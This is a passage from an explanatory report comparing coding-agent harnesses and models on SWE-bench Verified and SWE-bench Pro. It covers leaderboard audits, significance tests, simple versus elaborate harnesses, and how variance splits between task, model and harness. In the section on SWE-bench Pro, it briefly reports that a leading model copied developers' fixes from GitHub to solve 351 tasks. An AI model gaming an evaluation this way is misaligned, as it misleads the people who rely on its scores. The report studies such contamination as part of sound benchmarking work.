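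The most systematic comparison of harnesses is *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026), which audits 254 submissions to four SWE-bench leaderboards, 134 of them to Verified. Liu and colleagues used the published record of which tasks each system had solved, as it stood on 30 July 2026, and the description file that accompanies each entry, without running any models.

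Those files did not reliably identify the models. Only 61 of the 134 Verified entries (46%) had a single usable model tag. Some files gave a web address instead of a model name, and others used different names for the same model, such as `claude-sonnet-4` and `claude-4-sonnet`. After correcting the names by hand, Liu and colleagues had 34 harnesses and 30 models, in only 55 of the 1,020 possible combinations.

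The scores of the six harnesses with a GPT-4o entry spanned 78 tasks. That is the gap between Agentless's 194 and SWE-agent's 116, so apparently no entry with a usable GPT-4o tag had yet scored higher than Agentless. The top 30 entries on Verified, which used different models, spanned only 44 tasks.

Some of that range could come from changes within a harness or from chance. In five cases, the leaderboard had several entries for the same harness and model, and their scores typically differed by 27 tasks. The range for GPT-4o is almost three times as large.

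The nine harnesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks, an even wider range. The top score matches that of AgentScope, which Martinez and Franch found had used a second model, Qwen2.5, to choose among several attempts. A submission tagged with one model may therefore have used others as well.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether neighboring entries in the top 30 really differed. They used McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks that both systems solved or both failed. If one system alone solved b tasks and the other alone solved c, a real difference requires roughly

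|b − c| > 1.96 × √(b + c).

Neighboring entries typically had different results on 61 tasks, so their scores would have to differ by about 16 tasks to be statistically distinguishable. The usual gap was one task, and none of the 29 pairs differed significantly. By this standard, Agentless's two-task lead over AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o is too small to show that Agentless is better.

The leading systems had also come to solve mostly the same tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed another 51. Together they solved 449, only 13% more than the best one alone. A committee therefore has much less to gain from these systems than it did from the ten weaker systems of 2024.

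### Whether the best harness depends on the model

The best harness for Claude may not be the best for GPT-4o. To check this, Liu and colleagues took two harnesses that both had entries for the same two models, calculated the first harness's lead over the second with each model, and subtracted one lead from the other. The result is zero if switching harnesses changes both models' scores by the same amount.

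Each of the nine comparisons was recalculated 100,000 times to check whether its result could be due to the particular tasks. Each recalculation used 500 tasks drawn at random from the original 500, with repeats allowed. Six of the nine results were clearly different from zero, judged by a stricter threshold because running more tests produces more false alarms.

In two of them, the order of the harnesses reversed. Agentless beat AI/Run with GPT-4o but lost to it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and so did AutoCodeRover. The scores in Johnson and Helm's list show where the first reversal comes from:

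| Harness | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 194 | 254 |
| AI/Run, average of all entries | 127.5 | 263 |
| AI/Run, October 2024 entries only | 135 | 198 |

If we use the averages, as Liu and colleagues did, Agentless leads by 66.5 tasks with GPT-4o and trails by nine with Claude, a difference of 75.5 tasks. But EPAM submitted AI/Run with Claude three times, and its score rose from 198 in October 2024 to 277 in December and 314 in February 2025. EPAM submitted nothing with GPT-4o after October 2024.

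If only the October entries for AI/Run count, Agentless leads by 59 tasks with GPT-4o and 56 with Claude, and the reversal disappears. So the audit offers little evidence that AI/Run suited Claude especially well. More likely, EPAM improved its harness after it had stopped submitting results with GPT-4o. (Anthropic also released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so part of the rise could come from the model.)

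The random draws can't settle this, because they only show how much the result depends on the choice of tasks, not how much it depends on harness changes between entries or luck in a single run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the teams chose their harnesses and models together, and that the comparison doesn't show what caused the differences.

### Three possible reasons for the plateau

The scores may have stopped rising because GPT-4o had reached its limit, because developers had run out of ideas for better harnesses, or because they had stopped working with GPT-4o.

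GPT-4o was weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at this work. Switching Agentless from GPT-4o to Claude added 60 solved tasks on Verified, but that gap doesn't show that GPT-4o had reached its limit. On Lite, Agentless had a passing patch for 30 more tasks than it solved, and MentatBot solved 18 more than Agentless.

Martinez and Franch list no Verified result for MentatBot. If it had the same advantage over Agentless on Verified as on Lite, it would have solved about 230 tasks with GPT-4o, well above the record of 194. This estimate is rough, but it is a good reason to doubt that 194 was the most GPT-4o could solve.

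The model must have some limit. Sampling more patches with Agentless eventually stopped helping, and DeepSeek-V3 failed on many issues even when it had the exact location of the change. But those results depend on particular prompts and ways of choosing a patch, so each shows where one method stopped improving, not necessarily the model's limit.

A lack of new ideas is the least convincing explanation. AI/Run's rise from 198 to 314 tasks with Claude suggests that at least one team still had plenty of room to improve its harness. The same changes might have helped GPT-4o less if, for example, they relied on the model to notice and correct its own mistakes. SWE-agent's runs with GPT-4 Turbo mostly either succeeded early or failed slowly, so allowing more steps would probably not have helped much.

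The move to Claude is the explanation that best fits the dates. Anthropic's simple agent solved 245 tasks with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, six days before Agentless set the GPT-4o record. On 28 October, the day of that record, a commercial system called Solver solved 250. EPAM submitted its first Claude entry the next day, AutoCodeRover on 8 November and Agentless on 2 December. By July 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become the most common model on Verified.

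After that, a team had little reason to submit a GPT-4o result. A score of 45% would have broken the model's record by 31 tasks but still ranked below Anthropic's simple agent. A team that wanted to advertise its harness would have done better to spend the money on a run with Claude. Later researchers ran GPT-4o mainly as a baseline, so they had no need to find the best harness for it.

For this reason, the absence of higher scores is weak evidence that GPT-4o had reached its limit. The evidence would be much stronger if several teams had kept trying with GPT-4o and published their failures. The published attempts to get more out of the model, such as SWE-Search, did raise its score, but SWE-Search reported results only on Lite and started from a weaker harness than Agentless.

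Running a 2025 harness with GPT-4o on Verified would help distinguish between the explanations. If it scored far above 194, the plateau came from a lack of testing. If it stayed near 194 while the same harness version kept improving with Claude, the model would be the more likely cause. Several harnesses would need to show the same pattern, because a single harness might work poorly with GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues call for this kind of experiment, with every harness running every model under the same grader.

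Another test would be to sample many GPT-4o patches for each Verified task and count the tasks with at least one passing patch. A total close to 194 would suggest that the limit lies in the model or in how the harness searches and writes patches. A much higher total would show that the harness was failing to choose the passing patches. Giving GPT-4o the correct locations would then help separate bad searching from bad repairs.

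The GPT-4o snapshot used to set the record is probably no longer available, so researchers would first need to rerun Agentless with a later version to see whether it still solves about 194 tasks.

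## 2025 and 2026: newer models and simpler harnesses

By 2025, some researchers were removing parts of harnesses instead of adding them. That July, the team behind SWE-bench and SWE-agent released mini-SWE-agent, which has no file viewer, edit command or search commands. It solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4 but only about 23% with GPT-4o. A simple harness could therefore do well with a newer model, but GPT-4o did much better in the best harnesses of 2024 than in mini-SWE-agent.

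### One tool and a plain loop

The agent itself takes about 100 lines of Python, according to mini-SWE-agent's README, plus about 100 more for the environment, the connection to the model and the script that starts a run. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, describes the loop from the code:

1. The harness sends the model the task and the history of the run so far.
2. The model replies with text that contains a command for bash, the standard Linux shell.
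3. The harness picks the command out of the text, runs it and adds the output to the history.
4. The loop repeats until the task is complete.

This resembles the plain shell in which GPT-4 Turbo had solved at most 11% of Lite.

In its launch post (2025), the SWE-bench team explains why its earlier harness, SWE-agent, needed tips, messages and a linter. Early 2024 models would rerun a failed command unchanged, and if a command printed nothing, they acted as if it had never run. They also got the spacing in their edits wrong and became stuck in repeated attempts. By 2025, the team argues, AI companies had spent heavily on making their models good agents, so it asked how simple a harness could be and still score near the top. The simple harness scored 65%, compared with about 70% for most of the more elaborate agents.

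The SWE-bench team uses mini-SWE-agent for its "bash only" leaderboard and says it does not tune the configuration for higher scores. Version 1 of the agent reads commands from the model's text, while version 2 has the model issue them as structured tool calls, so scores from the two versions may not be comparable.

### GPT-4o in mini-SWE-agent

*SWE-ABS* reproduces results from the bash-only leaderboard, including a score of 23.2%, or 116 of 500 tasks, for the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. OpenLM's list of SWE-bench scores gives 21.62% for the same snapshot, which is not a whole number of tasks out of 500. Both scores are far below the 194 tasks that Agentless solved with the May 2024 snapshot. SWE-agent solved 116 tasks with the May snapshot, the same number that *SWE-ABS* reports for the November one.

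A comparison with the same snapshot is possible because *Multi-SWE-bench* ran the November version in adapted copies of three 2024 harnesses:

| Harness with GPT-4o, November 2024 snapshot | Verified tasks solved, of 500 |
|---|---|
| SWE-agent, adapted | 94 (18.8%) |
| mini-SWE-agent | 116 (23.2%) |
| OpenHands, adapted | 128 (25.6%) |
| Agentless, adapted | 181 (36.2%) |

Agentless solved 1.56 times as many tasks as mini-SWE-agent. This ratio probably understates its advantage, because the adapted copy of Agentless left out the tests that help choose among patches and showed the model whole files instead of skeletons. Agentless had done better on SWE-bench Lite with the tests and the skeletons.

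The simple loop did about as well with GPT-4o as the two agents that let the model choose its own steps. It lacked Agentless's fixed sequence of steps, which the newer models seemed to need much less.

### Nearly a whole project in one prompt

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Putting It All into Context*, simplified the harness in a different way. They went back to the single prompt of the retrieval baseline, but with Google models that can read one or two million tokens. All of a project's code is available from the start, so they wanted to know whether a model that could read most of it at once would still need search tools. Their method has four steps:

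1. The harness removes tests, files in other languages, comments and documentation from the project. This raises the share of Verified tasks whose project fits into two million tokens from 21% to 85%.
2. If the project is still too large, the model ranks its folders and files by name, and the harness includes as many as will fit. The files that needed fixing made it into the prompt 98.8% of the time.
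3. The model copies out the relevant code, reasons through the problem and writes a patch.
4. The harness collects eight patches and chooses one using Agentless's tests and vote.

The search and the patch-writing work without scaffolding or tools, which is how Jiang and colleagues describe the whole method, but the fourth step keeps the part of Agentless that had added the most solved tasks.

| Model | Project in the prompt | Agentless | OpenHands |
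|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | not tested | 36.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% | 32.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% | 47.8% | 46.4% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 30 more Verified tasks with the long prompt than with Agentless, a statistically significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 15 more, which could be due to chance. The long prompt cost $2.60 per task, compared with $0.25 for Agentless and $0.87 for OpenHands.

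The comparison also depends on how well Jiang and colleagues adapted the other harnesses. Agentless at first scored 11.0% with Gemini 1.5 Pro because it could not parse many of the model's replies. Fixing this raised the score to 32.0%. A harness built around the way one model writes its replies can therefore score much lower with another model, for reasons that have little to do with finding or fixing bugs.

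Long prompts still caused some of the problems that Jimenez and colleagues had seen with Claude 2. On a sample of 100 tasks, without the final selection step, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32%. Leaving the comments and documentation in the code lowered this to 27%. In a separate test with prompts of a million tokens, the model solved 32% with the right files at the front and 26% with them at the end. Removing the instruction to reason step by step had a larger effect, lowering the score from 32% to 9%.

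Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not read that much text, so Jiang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro choose six files and Claude write the patch. The pair scored 48.6%, while OpenHands had reported 58.0% with Claude alone. A model that could explore the project and run code therefore still had a clear advantage over one that could only read.

### Elaborate harnesses against the simple loop

Most of the newer models with published scores in both kinds of harness lost fewer points than GPT-4o did when run in mini-SWE-agent. The rows below are ordered roughly from oldest to newest model. The scores come from the launch post, *SWE-ABS*, *Multi-SWE-bench* and the archived SWE-bench leaderboard that Vals AI, a company that tests models, maintained until September 2026. The figure for xAI's own harness comes from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

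| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Another harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | Agentless, adapted: 36.2% | +13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | AI/Run: 76.8% | +11.8 |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | xAI's own: 72–75% | +14 to +17 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | OpenHands: 71.8% | +6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | Live-SWE-agent: 77.4% | +3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | OpenAI's Codex: 76.4% | −6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | Anthropic's Claude Code: 85.8% | −2.8 |

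The trend is suggestive, but some of these pairs are not well matched. OpenLM's list labels GPT-5's score in mini-SWE-agent as "medium" reasoning effort and a similar OpenHands score as "high", so the extra reasoning may explain part of that gap. Vals AI measured 69.0% for GPT-5 in mini-SWE-agent, which would cut the gap to 2.8 points. Live-SWE-agent is itself a fairly simple harness that starts with little more than bash and lets the model write its own tools as it works.

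In the last two rows, mini-SWE-agent also cost more and took longer. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.92 and took over nine minutes per task in mini-SWE-agent, compared with $0.67 and just over two minutes in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 cost about twice as much in mini-SWE-agent as in Codex and took almost four times as long. The companies' own harnesses may have stopped sooner. Vals AI acknowledges that a better harness may exist for any given model. By 2026, few teams were still submitting elaborate harnesses to Verified.

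The benchmark's weak tests may make the remaining difference between harnesses look smaller than it is. Under the stronger tests of *SWE-ABS*, Gemini 3 Pro falls to 65.4% in Live-SWE-agent and 56.8% in mini-SWE-agent, so the gap grows from 3.2 points to 8.6. This is only one pair of runs, but it is a reason not to conclude from the original scores that the harness had stopped mattering.

### Conflicting results on SWE-bench Pro

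Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model when the models are of similar strength and the tasks take many steps. Their main example comes from SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark that OpenAI recommended when it dropped Verified. In SEAL, the benchmark's standard harness, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points, which is about twice the range across the six models.

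The models in this comparison were similar because they were the six leading ones. Adding a much weaker model would have widened the 4.9-point range, even with the same harnesses.

The benchmark also had faults that could favor one harness over another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of its 731 public tasks. During an earlier round of repairs, the team found that one leading model had copied the developers' fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. A harness with web access could raise a model's score by allowing such copying, and the comparison of SEAL with Claude Code does not rule this out for Opus 4.5.

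For V2, Dan and colleagues blocked all network access except the connection to the model. They then ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on the 642 remaining tasks. Pi and OpenCode offer separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, while mini-SWE-agent has only bash and stops any command after 30 seconds.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
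| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task explained 31.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.65% and the harness 0.29%. Another 0.36% came from some models doing better in particular harnesses. The remaining 65% was variation between runs on the same task. Each pairing of model and harness had only one counted run per task, so that remainder mixes luck with any tendency of a model or harness to suit certain tasks.

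Token use depended more on the harness, at least for one model. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and half as many in Pi. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in each of the three harnesses.

### What a share of the variance depends on

These percentages are easy to misread. If a solved task counts as 1 and a failed one as 0, the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of all runs that succeeded. The harness's share is approximately

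variance of the harnesses' average scores / (p × (1 − p)).

In the V2 experiment, the three harnesses averaged 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2%, and the variance of these averages is 0.000158. Overall, 93.9% of runs succeeded, so the total variance is 0.057. Dividing the first variance by the second gives the harness's share, 0.28%, which is close to the published 0.29%. The model's share is calculated the same way from each model's average score.

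*Multi-SWE-bench* ran nine models in three harnesses on Verified in early 2025, and the same formula gives very different results for its scores:

| Experiment | Model | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, three models | 2.65% | 0.29% |
| *Multi-SWE-bench*, all nine models | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| *Multi-SWE-bench*, only GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.4% | 3.4% |

Across the nine models, Agentless averaged 39.3% and SWE-agent 19.3%. The choice of harness roughly doubled the average score but accounted for only 3.6% of the variance, because success depends so heavily on the task.

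The last row includes only four models of similar average strength, leaving out the strongest model and several weaker ones. The model's share falls by more than 90%, while the harness's share hardly changes. Someone could therefore make either models or harnesses appear to matter more by choosing which models to include.

The range of harnesses also matters. All three harnesses in the V2 test are competent coding loops. A poor harness can still greatly lower a strong model's score, even if switching between good ones changes little. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared SWE-agent with a general-purpose harness on 50 Verified tasks. GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the general-purpose harness, and GPT-4.1 scored 44% and 2%.

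A better harness also couldn't have helped Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 much, because they solved at least 95% of the V2 tasks in every harness. The harness made a larger difference for Inkling on the 51 hardest tasks, where it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues write that an experiment would refute their claim if it used comparable models and scores varied more between models than between harnesses. The V2 scores count against the claim only if Inkling, the weakest of the three models, is comparable with the other two. With Inkling included, the average variance between models is 4.6 times that between harnesses. Without it, the ratio falls to 1.2, and both variances are tiny.

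### Whether training replaced the harness

The SWE-bench team attributes mini-SWE-agent's success to newer models having learned to do what harnesses used to do for them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calls this "internalization". Developers train a model in interactive environments until it plans, uses tools, checks its work and recovers from mistakes on its own. Guo and colleagues do not expect the harness to disappear, since something must still run the commands, and they see the division of work between model and harness as a design choice.

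Researchers could test this explanation directly by training two copies of a model, one with practice in using tools and one without, and running both in a simple harness and an elaborate one. If the explanation is right, the elaborate harness should help the copy that practiced less than it helps the other.

*SWE-Dev* provides part of such a test. It trained a small open model, GLM-4-9B, for software engineering and ran it in OpenHands. The model's score on Verified rose by 12.0 points to 13.6%, so training can raise a score with the harness unchanged. But this comparison used only one harness, so it cannot show whether the model learned the skills that an elaborate harness supplies.

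The *Multi-SWE-bench* scores come closer, because they include two successive versions of Claude in the same three harnesses:

| Model | Agentless | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| o1 | 48.2% | 28.8% | 16.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.4% | 24.8% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.6% | 45.8% | 52.2% |

The newer Claude gained only 2.2 points in Agentless, which runs a fixed sequence of steps. It gained 13.2 points in OpenHands and 21.0 in SWE-agent, where the model decides what to do next. If it had only become better at writing code, its Agentless score should have risen more. This is the best evidence here for the explanation, because the fixed sequence lost its advantage just as the model got better at working without one.

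Practice with tools still may not be the cause, because the two versions of Claude may differ in many other ways. The adapted harnesses may also have worked poorly with some models. OpenAI's o1 did much better than GPT-4o in Agentless but worse in OpenHands. Acting as an agent may be a separate skill from solving coding problems, or o1's replies may just not have fit OpenHands' format.

Other findings fit the explanation and its rivals equally well. In the V2 experiment, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 spent at least 30% of their working time on testing, building and checking code in every harness. Runs that tested the code after the last edit had about twice the odds of success. Agentless had run the tests on GPT-4o's patches, while these models ran tests themselves. Any generally stronger model might do the same, even without special training. Newer models also use far more text. Claude Opus 5 averaged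 1.09 million tokens per Verified task in mini-SWE-agent, over four times what GPT-4 Turbo had used per Lite task in SWE-agent.

Memorization is another possible explanation, because a model that remembers a fix needs little help finding the right file or checking its patch. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) included GPT-4o in its experiments on Verified partly because earlier studies had found less contamination in it than in newer models. The V2 results do not rule out memorization, since the fixes were public before the models came out.

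The latest scores on Verified make memorization hard to dismiss. By September 2026, Vals AI had stopped testing new models on the benchmark because it was saturated, and Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent, failing only 15 of 500 tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI had found seriously faulty. Opus 5 may have memorized the fixes, but it may also have guessed details that the issues left out, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict about some tasks.
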